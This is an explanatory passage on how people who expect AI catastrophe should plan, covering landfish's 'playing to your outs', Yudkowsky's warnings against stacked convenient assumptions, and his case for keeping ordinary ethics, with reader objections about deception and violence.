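Assuming convenient facts is different, because a campaigner who thinks "we are all dead unless China agrees, so I will assume that China agrees" has stopped planning for the world as it probably is. Yudkowsky warns that people rarely make just one such assumption. If they make three independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, their plan fits only 0.8 percent of possible futures, and they may neglect ordinary work that would have helped in many of the others.

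landfish draws the line between an assumption that is merely comfortable and a step that any successful plan needs. If every workable treaty needs a way to monitor chips, an engineer can reasonably work on monitoring without knowing whether China will ever sign. The engineer isn't assuming that the other steps will succeed, only that monitoring will be necessary if they do.

Readers of landfish's article objected that real life differs from Magic, where a player can list the cards left in the deck. Nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so someone who believes there is only one out may ruin others they failed to notice. For example, a campaigner might lose a politician's goodwill by demanding an immediate ban, and with it the politician's help with a weaker law that would have worked. One reader added that if an out is simply that things will go less badly than expected, ordinary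 careful play is usually better.

landfish accepts that people first have to look for outs, and that this may take most of their time. One way to do so is to change the kind of work. In 2024, MIRI said that it would probably give policy and communications a higher priority than research, which had been its main activity for many years.

### Keeping to ordinary ethics

In the same essay, Yudkowsky argues that people who think humanity is nearly doomed should still follow ordinary moral rules. He imagines someone who robs a bank to help the poor and counts only the money the poor receive. This person overlooks other consequences that a correct calculation would include. The robber may go to prison, people will trust one another less, and the cause will look criminal.

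He gives the same answer to people who would hide the danger to keep the public calm, or exaggerate the hope to raise money. If people who want to prevent a catastrophe lie, others have no reason to believe them when a real opportunity appears and they need others to act quickly. Low odds also weaken the usual excuse for breaking a rule, that the result will justify it, because by the rule-breaker's own estimate the plan will almost certainly fail.

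One reader replied that people should break moral rules if doing so would raise the chance of survival by even 1 in 100,000. Another answered that most people's judgements about such small gains are unreliable, and that they often mistake a loss for a gain. A gain of 1 in 100,000 is 0.001 percentage points. If the plan also has a 1 percent chance of lowering the chance of survival by 1 point, the expected harm is 0.01 points, ten times the gain. Few people planning a deception or a crime could show that the risk of such harm is below 1 percent.

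A reader of landfish's article pointed out that doing great damage is much easier than solving a difficult problem. A message that inspires thousands of people to useful work can still do harm overall if it persuades a few that violence is necessary. landfish rejects violent plans as badly conceived and unlikely to work, and thinks "playing to your outs" does not justify them.
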